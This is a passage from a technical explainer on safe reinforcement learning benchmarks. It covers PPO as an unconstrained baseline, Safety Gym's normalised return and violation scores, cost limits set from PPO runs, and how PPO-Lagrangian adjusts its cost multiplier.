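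Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO) is another code collection from Peking University. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used its implementations of CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and the PPO-based algorithm of Chow and colleagues as baselines in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. Reusing established baselines from libraries like these is easier than writing new ones, which helps keep the same few algorithms in use.

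### The case for a shared backbone

Suppose two safe agents both stay under the cost limit, but one uses PPO and earns a return of 20, while the other uses an off-policy algorithm and earns 26. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the second agent has a better way of handling cost or just a better underlying learning algorithm.

If a constrained agent and an unconstrained one both use PPO, with the same networks, amount of data and update, a difference in their results is much more likely to come from how they handle cost. Unconstrained PPO then serves as a control, because it is the same program without the cost handling.

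Tomilin and colleagues give this as a reason for testing mostly PPO-based methods. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) make the same argument for TRPO in *GUARD*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. They built seven constrained methods on TRPO, gave all of them policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained them by the same procedure, and used plain TRPO as the unconstrained baseline.

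A shared backbone removes some sources of unfairness, but a setting that suits one method may still hold back another. For example, on Tomilin and colleagues' block-pushing task, lowering the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' rewards and moved them from behind another method, FOCOPS, to ahead of it. An experimenter who used 0.3 for every method would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well those three handle cost. Tuning each method separately helps but requires many more training runs.

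An experiment's conclusions may also apply only to the underlying algorithm it used. Tomilin and colleagues combined a Lagrange multiplier with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. With a cost limit of 25, the SAC version ended with costs of 5.4 on a goal-and-hazard task and 0.4 on a task with a speed limit, while the PPO version used most of the allowed cost and earned more reward. Someone who tested only the SAC version might conclude that Lagrange multipliers make agents overcautious, even though the combination with SAC was at least partly responsible.

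The best design is probably to repeat the comparison with two underlying algorithms, as Chow and colleagues did with PPO and DDPG and Ray and colleagues did for the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. If a method for handling cost works well with both, its success is less likely to depend on which one is used.

### Simple code and fast simulation

PPO is also easy to modify. Schulman and colleagues pointed out that implementing it takes only a few lines of changes to an ordinary policy gradient program. A researcher who wants to add a cost term can often change only the advantage estimates. CPO is harder to work with because each update solves a small constrained problem using conjugate gradients and then runs a line search. Chow and colleagues objected that these steps prevent the whole system from being trained by backpropagation.

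More recently, PPO has benefited from simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a GPU. Because an on-policy algorithm like PPO alternates regularly between collecting data and updating the policy, software can compile the simulation and the learning into one program that runs entirely on the GPU. An off-policy algorithm is harder to compile this way because it has to keep writing to a replay buffer and reading scattered entries back from it.

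In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues compared the training speed of PPO and SAC on a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. They trained each for 500 million steps on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. PPO processed 621,000 steps per second and finished in 13 minutes, while SAC processed 206,000 and took 41 minutes. The SAC run used 2,048 parallel copies of the task, kept the latest million steps in its buffer and trained on each step about 16 times on average, so it spent some of the extra time learning more from each step.

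That extra learning did not give SAC a clear advantage by the end. The researchers compared PPO and SAC on four tasks, with and without a Lagrange multiplier, and neither family dominated. With the multiplier, SAC scored 4,988 to PPO's 2,719 on a task where a humanoid must move forward beneath a height limit, and was slightly ahead on the reaching task. PPO was ahead on the other two.

A threefold difference in speed matters because benchmarking requires so many runs. The main evaluation by Tomilin and colleagues involved hundreds of training runs and took two weeks on one GPU. If SAC-based methods had slowed every run threefold, it would have taken about six weeks.

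However, these experiments gave every algorithm far more data than a physical robot could collect. Results with less data look quite different. Ji and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on reward alone for one million steps on six simulated robots, using tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym:

| Robot | PPO return | SAC return |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 5,456 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 11,489 |
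| Hopper | 2,680 | 3,598 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 6,040 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 46 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 4,419 |

SAC did better than PPO on five of the six tasks, with more than three times PPO's return on HalfCheetah and more than five times on Humanoid. These figures come from OmniSafe's implementations. In Tianshou, another library that Ji and colleagues tested, SAC did better on all six. PPO is therefore most useful as a reference when simulation is fast, and much less useful when each step is slow or difficult to collect.

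Chow and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2019. Their DDPG-based agents usually learned faster than their PPO-based agents, which they attributed to DDPG's reuse of old data, but the PPO-based agents controlled cost more tightly. They then used DDPG for both the unconstrained baseline and the safe policy in a navigation task meant for a real robot. The robot travelled 500 metres around an office using the safe policy.

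### Other unconstrained references

TRPO is the most common alternative to PPO in the work described here. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because several safe algorithms build on it. Xu and colleagues gave a similar reason for using it as a baseline for ESB-CPO, a version of CPO that loosens the constraint early in training. They added that TRPO was "a good enough baseline to show the unconstrained situations".

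They also used the TRPO run to choose a cost limit for a task with Safety Gym's four-legged robot. They set the limit close to TRPO's average cost, so it hardly restricted the agent, and a constrained method should then achieve about the same return as TRPO. ESB-CPO eventually did, but some of the other methods had much lower returns. Their low returns therefore point to a weakness in how they learned, which a comparison under a strict limit could easily have hidden.

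TRPO may be the better baseline for navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues trained TRPO and PPO on reward alone for ten million steps on 14 tasks. TRPO had the higher average return on nine, including seven of the eight navigation tasks, while PPO did better on four of the six running and swimming tasks. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between evaluation runs, so they are weak evidence that either algorithm achieves higher returns.

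The difference in consistency is clearer, as TRPO's returns varied less than PPO's on all eight navigation tasks. On the basic goal task with Safety Gym's simplest robot, TRPO averaged 27.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and PPO averaged 25.4 with a standard deviation of 5.4. PPO's greater variability is a drawback in a baseline because noise in its score affects every comparison with it.

For methods further from PPO, the shared-backbone argument implies a different baseline. A constrained version of SAC should be compared with plain SAC. A method that plans with a learned model of its environment should be compared with the same planner without the constraint, since otherwise the benefits of planning would distort the estimate of how much performance is lost to the constraint. PPO can still be useful as an additional baseline for comparison with earlier papers, but comparing against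 it no longer isolates the effect of the constraint.

PPO's position is due partly to convention, not only to best performance. New papers use PPO because earlier papers did and because the libraries include it. This is defensible because a familiar baseline makes it easier to notice when something has gone wrong in an experiment, and readers already know roughly what to expect from it.

But relying on one baseline can also mislead researchers about whether pursuing reward in a task leads an agent to break the cost limit. In Tomilin and colleagues' humanoid task with a height limit, unconstrained PPO stayed within the cost limit, which suggests that an agent pursuing reward has no reason to exceed it. Unconstrained SAC, trained on the same task for the same number of steps, exceeded the cost limit.

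## How a PPO run sets the scoring scale and the cost limit

Each task has its own units of reward. A return of 8 may be excellent for a robot that pushes a box and poor for one that collects goals, so researchers who want to average results over many tasks need a common scale. Many use the return of an unconstrained PPO run as the unit. In some tasks, a PPO run also determines how much cost the safe agents may incur.

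### The tasks in Safety Gym

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point is the simplest robot. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it has to coordinate to turn or go straight, and Doggo has four legs with three joint controls each. In the Goal task, the robot travels to a series of goals, in Button it presses whichever button the simulator highlights, and in Push it moves a box into a series of goal areas.

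Each of the nine combinations comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 adds some unsafe elements and Level 2 adds many more, and together these two levels give 18 constrained environments. Besides hazards, these environments contain fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. The cost of a single step is capped at 1, so hitting a vase while inside a hazard incurs no more cost than doing either alone.

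The environments record cost but do not set a limit on it. Ray and colleagues consider the limit the human designer's decision, and they chose d = 25 for every environment. They trained PPO, TRPO, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The Lagrangian versions subtract weighted cost from reward, and the weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit. They ran each algorithm with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They tuned the algorithms by hand and warned readers not to treat the results as each algorithm's best possible performance.

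### Three scores relative to PPO

At the end of training, Ray and colleagues computed three scores for each agent. With J for return, C for cost per episode and ρ for cost rate, the scores for a policy π are:

normalised return = J(π) / J(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, C(π) − d) / max(10⁻⁶, C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ(π) / ρ(PPO)

PPO's return and cost are averages over its last five training epochs, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. PPO therefore scores about 1 on all three measures if its return is positive and its cost is above the limit.

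Suppose the cost limit is 25, PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 75, and another agent has a return of 8 and a cost of 30. The second agent's normalised return is 8/20 = 0.4. Its cost is 5 above the limit and PPO's is 50 above, so its normalised violation is 5/50 = 0.1. These scores depend on how well PPO was trained. If a better implementation raised PPO's return to 25, the second agent's normalised return would drop to 0.32, although its behaviour had not changed.

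The cost rate is the total cost an agent has incurred during training divided by the number of steps it has taken, so it covers all of training and not only the final policy. With episodes of 1,000 steps and d = 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. Ray and colleagues chose this measure because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step. They count all cost, including cost below the limit, because they argue that equal amounts of cost usually represent equal amounts of harm.

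They acknowledge that averaging over a very long run can hide a dangerous start, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that does not, regardless of return. Among agents that meet it, one ranks above another if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. When they compare averages over many environments, they first check whether the violation is zero, or within noise of zero, and only then compare return and cost rate.

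### When PPO's cost is close to the limit

Suppose PPO's cost in the example had been 26 instead of 75. PPO's excess would then be 1, and the second agent's violation would be 5/1 = 5, fifty times its earlier score, even though its cost is still 30. If chance lowered PPO's cost to 25.5, the score would double to 10.

At a PPO cost of exactly 25, the denominator would be zero, and below 25 it would be negative, which would give a violation a negative score. The floor of 10⁻⁶ prevents both, but it turns the second agent's violation into 5 divided by a millionth, or 5 million. In an average over 18 environments, that one result would contribute about 278,000 and far outweigh the other 17. Only agents within the limit are unaffected, because their numerator is zero.

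Ray and colleagues did not run into this problem, because PPO exceeded the limit in all 18 environments. Its average violation score of 1.0 implies this, since PPO would score 0 in any environment where it met the limit.

Even when PPO is well over the limit, the formula can give very different scores to agents with similar costs. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports raw costs for a larger set of tasks, also with d = 25. An ant-shaped robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian on a circling task had a cost of 63.9, and a Point robot trained with FOCOPS on a pushing task had a cost of 62.6, both about two and a half times the limit. PPO's costs on the two tasks were 420.3 and 57.8, so Safety Gym's formula would give the first agent a violation of 0.10 and the second 1.15. The first agent appears close to compliant only because PPO's cost on that task was so high.

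### Results on the 18 environments

Averaged over all 18 environments and three seeds, Ray and colleagues' scores were as follows, from the highest return to the lowest:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

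The two Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated violations but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, neither ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. CPO kept most of PPO's return but ranks below both because its violation was far from zero.

An average of ratios gives every environment equal weight, so it depends heavily on which environments it includes. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.354 on the Level 1 tasks and 0.126 on the Level 2 tasks. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments for researchers with little computing power, and on those six PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.38 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.565. Both scores are more than 50% higher than on the full set. The six include only one Level 2 task and one Doggo task, the kinds on which constrained methods did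 worst, so scores from the small set are not comparable with scores from the full set.

Three seeds are also very few. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds. Their tasks were different, but if Safety Gym's are similarly noisy, differences such as 0.24 against 0.331 could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap in violation between the Lagrangian methods, at about 0.02, and CPO, at about 0.59.

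### The contradiction with CPO's earlier results

Achiam and colleagues presented CPO in 2017 as the first general-purpose method for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee that every policy during training would nearly satisfy the constraints, and they reported that it enforced constraints on simulated robots. Lagrangian methods offer no such guarantee during training. In Safety Gym, however, CPO failed to fully meet the cost limit on virtually every task, while the Lagrangian methods met it more or less reliably. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, state that this contradicts the 2017 result.

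CPO's guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It bounds the expected discounted cost after an update by:

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the limit on KL divergence, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions change expected cost in the worst state. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. If cost is at most 1 per step, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound can be informative only if ε is below about 0.07. The bound also applies only when each update's problem is solved exactly, and CPO only approximates the solution.

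Ray and colleagues blame these approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than those previously used to test CPO. They also left out the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used in their 2017 system to adjust the cost signal, so the comparison with the earlier results is less direct.

Later experiments support the idea that the type of task matters. Ji and colleagues compared three separate implementations of CPO, including OpenAI's, on four navigation tasks. All three exceeded the limit on every task, so a bug in one implementation is unlikely to be the cause. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), who introduced FOCOPS in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, tested CPO on six tasks where a robot has to run without going too fast. CPO's average cost was below the limit on all six, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four, by between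 5% and 17%. CPO's poor results in Safety Gym are good evidence about navigation among randomly placed hazards, but they don't show that Lagrangian methods control cost better on other kinds of task.

### The failure on Doggo

The averages over all 18 environments also hide large differences between robots:

| Algorithm | Point return | Car return | Doggo return | Doggo violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
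| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

On Doggo, where PPO learned to walk and earned high returns, the Lagrangian methods kept cost close to the limit but earned almost no return. A robot that barely moves rarely touches a hazard, so their low violation is not evidence that they had learned to walk safely. CPO learned to move, but it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which had no information about cost.

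Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, found the same pattern with other algorithms. They trained five constrained methods on four Doggo tasks, and the highest normalised return on any task was 0.08. Their own method, LBPO, produced no unsafe policies during training on these tasks, but its normalised return never exceeded 0.012. They trained for 20 million steps, a fifth as long as Ray and colleagues, so some of the methods might have improved with more time. Ray and colleagues' results suggest that more time would not have been enough for the Lagrangian methods.

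### Scales in later benchmarks

Researchers have since kept, changed or dropped the PPO scale:

| Source | Return divided by | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | PPO's return | Excess cost divided by PPO's excess; cost rate divided by PPO's |
| Sikchi and colleagues | PPO's return, with negative scores raised to zero | Share of policies during training that broke the limit |
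| Ji and colleagues | PPO's return | Cost divided by the limit |
| Tomilin and colleagues | Best final return of a constrained method | Average excess during training divided by the limit |

Dividing cost by the limit removes the instability in Safety Gym's formula. The agent with a cost of 30 scores 30/25 = 1.2 whether PPO's cost is 75, 26 or 10, and any score above 1 is a violation. The ant and Point robots, with similar costs of 63.9 and 62.6, get similar scores of 2.56 and 2.51. The method needs a limit above zero, so it cannot score a task in which no unsafe event is acceptable. The score also doesn't show how much safer an agent is than PPO, but Ji and colleagues list PPO's score beside the others, so readers can work out the difference.

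Ji and colleagues still divide return by PPO's, and this has a similar weakness when PPO earns very little. On a task where an ant-shaped robot pushes a box, PPO's return was only 0.46. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.06 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.14, which become normalised returns of 0.13 and 0.30. A difference of 0.08 therefore makes TRPO-Lagrangian look more than twice as good. On a task where the same robot travels to goals, which counts equally in an average, PPO earned 82, so the same difference would change the normalised return by about 0.001.

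Raising negative scores to zero, as Sikchi and colleagues do, limits how much one bad run can lower an average. It also gives the same score to a robot that does nothing and one that moves away from its goal. Ji and colleagues keep negative scores, and the lowest on their pushing tasks is −0.84.

Tomilin and colleagues left PPO out of their return scale in CRAX. To measure how quickly each constrained method learns, they averaged its reward over all of training and divided by the highest final reward of any constrained method on that task. They call the result reward efficiency. They excluded PPO because a reference set by a method that ignores cost would "compress all constrained methods toward zero" on tasks where safety requires giving up a lot of reward.

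In their results for the easiest version of a task where a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit, PPO finished with a reward of 5,376. Of the four methods in the efficiency comparison, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest final reward, 2,443. A method that reached 2,443 immediately and stayed there would score about 1 with PPO-Lagrangian as the reference and about 0.45 with PPO. Using PPO as the reference would shrink the differences between the constrained methods in the same proportion.

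However, reward efficiency cannot show how much return an agent has given up for safety. It also depends on which methods are compared, since adding a stronger one lowers the other methods' scores. The reference agent may also be unsafe. On the easiest circling task, P3O, a version of PPO that increases a penalty on cost while the agent exceeds the limit, had the highest final reward of the four methods, but its final cost was 29, above the limit of 25.

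Unlike the cost rate, Tomilin and colleagues' measure of safety during training counts only cost above the limit, so episodes below the limit can't compensate for episodes above it. If a run alternates between policies with a cost of 0 and policies with a cost of 50, its average cost is 25, and its cost rate exactly meets Ray and colleagues' criterion. Tomilin and colleagues' measure gives it a score of 0.5, because half of the policies exceed the limit of 25 by 100%. A run with a steady cost of 25 scores 0. The measure addresses the weakness Ray and colleagues acknowledged, but it ignores harm below the limit, so steady costs of 0 and 25 get the same score.

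### Limits taken from PPO's speed

In the examples so far, a researcher chose the cost limit and used PPO only to set the scale. For robots that run, researchers have also used PPO to decide what counts as safe, because there is no obvious speed at which a simulated ant becomes dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues used a PPO run to set the cost limit, d, in their 2020 experiments. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, so the total cost reflected how fast it moved over the episode. They trained a PPO agent on reward alone for a million steps, measured its total cost, and set d at half that amount. The limits ranged from 20.14 for a humanoid to 151.99 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They also tested FOCOPS with limits at 25% and 75% of PPO's cost, and it learned to meet both of these as well as the 50% limit.

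Safety-Gymnasium uses PPO's speed differently. According to the *Safe Velocity* page of its documentation, the developers trained PPO for a million steps and set a speed threshold at half of the robot's maximum speed after convergence. Each step above the threshold has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. PPO therefore determines which steps are unsafe, but the number of unsafe steps allowed per episode is chosen separately and is usually 25. With that limit, a robot can exceed the threshold for only 25 steps per episode, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' version it can move fast for much of an episode if it moves slowly for the rest.

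This rule ensures that reward and cost conflict. The robots earn reward for speed, and a PPO agent moving near its top speed exceeds the threshold almost all the time. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO exceeded the threshold on 900 to 960 of the 1,000 steps in an episode on four of the six running and swimming tasks. The design of these tasks guarantees that they are not trivially safe, so they don't need a separate check.

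The rule also largely determines how much return a safe agent must lose. If reward were exactly proportional to speed, an agent that never exceeded half of PPO's speed could earn at most half of PPO's return. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return averaged 0.55 across the six tasks. It was higher on the humanoid task, at 0.72, probably because the humanoid also earns reward for staying upright. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%, but much of this result follows from setting the threshold at half of PPO's speed rather than from the algorithm. The loss of reward would probably have been much smaller with a threshold at three quarters of PPO's speed.

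### How stable are these thresholds?

A threshold that depends on one algorithm's training run can change when someone repeats the run. The documentation lists two versions of the thresholds. The table gives them in metres per second, next to the limits for the easiest level of the speed task in CRAX:

| Robot | Safety-Gymnasium v0 | Safety-Gymnasium v1 | CRAX Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
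| HalfCheetah | 2.88 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Hopper | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | 2.35 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Walker2d | 1.71 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Swimmer | 0.05 | 0.23 | none |

Between the two versions, the threshold doubled for Hopper (a one-legged robot), rose almost fivefold for Swimmer, and fell by 40% for Humanoid. If the developers used the half-speed rule both times, the humanoid's top speed must have been about 4.7 metres per second in the first version and 2.8 in the second. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the robots and the nominal rule are the same.

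A million steps may also be too few for some robots. PPO's return on the humanoid task was 1,106 after a million steps in the OmniSafe experiments and 9,118 in Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium results. At a million steps the humanoid was probably still learning to stay upright, so half its speed at that point is a questionable standard for a robot that can run. This may also explain why the humanoid had the lowest cost limit of Zhang and colleagues' six robots, since a robot that soon falls over accumulates little total speed.

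Tomilin and colleagues describe the speed limits in CRAX as 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. But all five Level 1 limits match Safety-Gymnasium's current thresholds to two decimal places, and those thresholds are supposed to be half of an unconstrained agent's top speed. If both descriptions were correct, 2.62 metres per second would be both the ant's unconstrained speed and half its unconstrained top speed.

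The simplest explanation is that the "baseline" in CRAX is Safety-Gymnasium's threshold, not an agent's speed. Tomilin and colleagues say that their speed tasks derive from Safety-Gymnasium and that the ant's limit matches. Both descriptions could be true if an unconstrained ant typically ran at half its top speed, but this is implausible because Ji and colleagues' PPO ant exceeded its threshold, about 2.6 in both versions, on 944 of 1,000 steps. It is also unlikely that five robots in a new simulator would reproduce the old thresholds by coincidence.

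On this reading, the three levels in CRAX allow about 50%, 37.5% and 25% of the original PPO agent's top speed. PPO's cost on the easiest humanoid speed task was 1,153 per episode, 46 times what the benchmark allows, whereas a limit equal to an unconstrained agent's speed would hardly restrict a robot. CRAX also trains its agents for 500 million steps, so its robots may become much faster than the ones used to set the thresholds.

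### Testing whether a limit matters

A cost limit is "binding" if it rules out the policies that earn the most reward. If it is not binding, an ideal constrained algorithm would lose no return by meeting it. A PPO run is a quick test of this because PPO trains on reward alone. If its policy still ends up under the limit, the limit is probably not binding.

In CRAX, PPO stayed under the Level 1 cost limit of 25 on two tasks. Its cost was 20.2 on Humanoid Height, where a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones on the ground. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that these limits do not bind, so methods can differ only in reward. Safety Gym's violation formula would be useless on both tasks, because PPO's excess cost is negative and the formula would use its floor of 10⁻⁶ instead.

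Comparison with PPO can expose problems in constrained methods. On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a reward of 2,793 and a cost of 6.4, while PPO earned a reward of 5,230. PPO also stayed within the cost limit, so the limit does not explain PPO-Lagrangian's lower reward. The cause must be something else, such as excessive caution or unlucky training runs.

However, the trained PPO agent may not have found the best possible policy, and an agent that learned the task better might earn more and exceed the limit. The evidence that a better agent would also stay within the limit is fairly strong for Walker Pathway. At Level 2, where the hazard zones are closer together, PPO earned 10,434, compared with 8,262 at Level 1, and its cost was still only 21.8. An agent that good would probably incur even less cost at Level 1, where the hazards are sparser. The evidence is weaker for Humanoid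 Height, because PPO's cost was closer to the limit and unconstrained SAC exceeded it.

PPO can show that a cost limit is too loose, but not that it is too strict. To check for a limit that is too strict, researchers can train an agent to minimise cost and ignore reward. Sikchi and colleagues did this for all their tasks, because LBPO needs a safe policy to start from. On the harder Goal task for Point, they could not find a safe policy even this way, and they attributed every method's violations there to the environment. That conclusion seems too strong, because a robot that stands still outside the hazards should incur little or no cost, and Ray and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian agents had an average violation of only 0.014 on the six Point tasks, including this one. Training on cost alone can fail to find a safe policy even when one exists, and PPO can likewise fall short of the highest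 possible return.

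## How PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost constraint to PPO

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its weight on cost during training. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and is unrelated to the λ used in advantage estimation. The method replaces a simpler one that keeps the weight fixed.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

With a fixed weight λ, the agent maximises J(π) − λC(π). The invented robot from earlier can drive straight through the hazards (return 30, cost 60), take a detour (return 26, cost 10) or stay put (return 0, cost 0). Driving straight scores 30 − 60λ and the detour scores 26 − 10λ. The robot therefore drives straight if λ is below 0.08, takes the detour if λ is between 0.08 and 2.6, and stays put if λ is higher.

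A designer who wants to keep the cost below 25 needs a weight in the middle range, but knowing the limit does not help to find it. The lower end, 0.08, is the 4 units of return that the hazards save divided by the 50 units of cost they add. The upper end, 2.6, is 26 divided by 10. Calculating either requires the returns and costs of the best policies, which training is supposed to find. If every reward were multiplied by 10, the range would become 0.8 to 26, even though the task and the limit would be the same.

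A fixed weight also can't single out the best policy if the robot may randomise. Driving straight in 30% of episodes and taking the detour in the rest has an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected return of 27.2, which is higher than the return from always taking the detour. At λ = 0.08, every mixture of the two routes scores 25.2, so the weight doesn't favour this one. With a slightly lower weight, the robot always drives straight, and with a slightly higher one, it always takes the detour.

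Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how return and cost depend on the weight. They trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run, and then picked the best weight for each of two cost limits, 10 and 25. On a circling task, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return only slightly, from 45.2 to 43.4. On a goal task with the same robot, it reduced the return from 23.8 to 5.8.

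Even with these weights, which were chosen after the results were known, the average cost exceeded the limit in four of the eight combinations of navigation task and limit. The study took 2,480 training runs in total, so searching for a weight this way is impractical for each new task.

### From a constraint to a moving weight

The Lagrangian method starts from a function that includes the limit:

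L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent picks λ to make L as small as possible once the policy is fixed. If the policy meets the limit, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the return. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. A policy that maximises L against this opponent must therefore meet the limit and, among the policies that do, have the highest return. This gives a problem equivalent to the constrained one:

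max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

In practice, algorithms look for a good policy at the current λ and then adjust λ, which is closer to the opposite order, with the minimum on the outside. Changing the order can change the answer, but Spoor and colleagues cite a proof by Paternain and colleagues that it does not in constrained reinforcement learning, at least for exact solutions.

In the robot example with d = 25, L is 30 − 35λ for driving straight, 26 + 15λ for the detour and 25λ for staying put. The maximum of these three values is lowest at λ = 0.08, where it equals 27.2, the return of the best mixture. Finding the right weight is therefore an optimisation problem, and an algorithm can search for the weight during training.

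Ray and colleagues do this by gradient ascent on the policy's weights and gradient descent on λ. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), so the update is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a learning rate. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, an average cost of 65 raises λ by 0.4. The limit d affects training only through this update, because λd does not depend on the policy and so drops out of the policy gradient.

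### One iteration

The PPO-Lagrangian program in OmniSafe repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch, recording reward and cost separately.
2. Estimate two advantages for every step. The reward advantage is the usual one, and the cost advantage is how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average action in that state. Each has its own value network.
3. Compare the average cost of recent episodes with d and update λ.
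4. Combine the advantages into A = (A_reward − λA_cost) / (1 + λ).
5. Train the policy on A with PPO's ordinary clipped objective, and train both value networks.

Some earlier methods used a single value network to predict reward minus λ times cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate value networks for reward and cost because λ may change quickly. Each change would make a combined network's predictions out of date, but separate predictions remain usable whatever λ is.

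Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large λ from producing very large policy updates, which could destabilise training. It gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, reward counts for 10% and cost for 90%.

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +3:

| λ | A_reward − λA_cost | After division | Effect on the shortcut | Clipping removes the gradient |
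|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | More likely | Above a ratio of 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Slightly more likely | Above 1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | Less likely | Below 0.8 |
| 9 | −25 | −2.5 | Much less likely | Below 0.8 |

At λ = 0, the update is the same as in ordinary PPO, so an agent that stays below the limit for long enough goes back to training on reward alone until its cost rises again. At λ = 0.5, the shortcut's combined advantage is still slightly positive, so training encourages it. The combined advantage changes sign at λ = 2/3, and at λ = 1 training discourages the shortcut.

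Clipping then limits decreases in the probability ratio instead of increases. If the shortcut's ratio has reached 1.3, the sample has no gradient at λ = 0.5, because PPO has already made a good action likely enough. At λ = 1, the sample has a gradient that lowers the ratio until it falls below 0.8. The division does not affect where clipping starts, because it never changes the sign of the combined advantage.

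### Normalisation and clipping in the code

The formula leaves out adjustments to the advantages that affect what λ means. Before combining the advantages, OmniSafe can standardise the reward advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The equivalent option for cost advantages only subtracts the mean, although the documentation describes it as the same trick.

If the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 4 before standardising, a λ of 0.5 penalises each unit of cost as much as a loss of 2 units of reward. The standard deviation changes as the agent learns, so the trade-off between reward and cost can change even if λ is constant. One benefit of standardising is that multiplying all rewards by 10 no longer affects the policy update.

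FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, divides the reward and cost advantages by their respective standard deviations. This makes λ independent of the units of cost as well, but it can amplify noise. If a nearly safe agent's cost advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it makes them ten times as large.

Implementations of PPO-Lagrangian also differ in how they apply clipping. OmniSafe combines the advantages and clips the result. FSRL clips only the reward term, while Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately. For the shortcut at λ = 0.5 and a ratio of 1.3, OmniSafe's objective has no gradient. In the other two, clipping removes the reward term's gradient but not the cost term's, and the remaining gradient pushes the ratio back down. The same sample can therefore produce different updates, and results from one library may not carry over to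 another.

The update of λ also varies. In OmniSafe, the user chooses the optimiser for λ and can set an upper bound on λ. With an optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, the change in λ is no longer proportional to the excess cost. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial λ or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that small values can lead to constraint violations. The user of the Lagrangian method thus chooses an initial λ and a learning rate instead of a fixed penalty. These are easier to choose because updates can still correct a poor initial λ during the run, whereas a poor fixed penalty stays wrong throughout.

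### Why the multiplier lags behind cost

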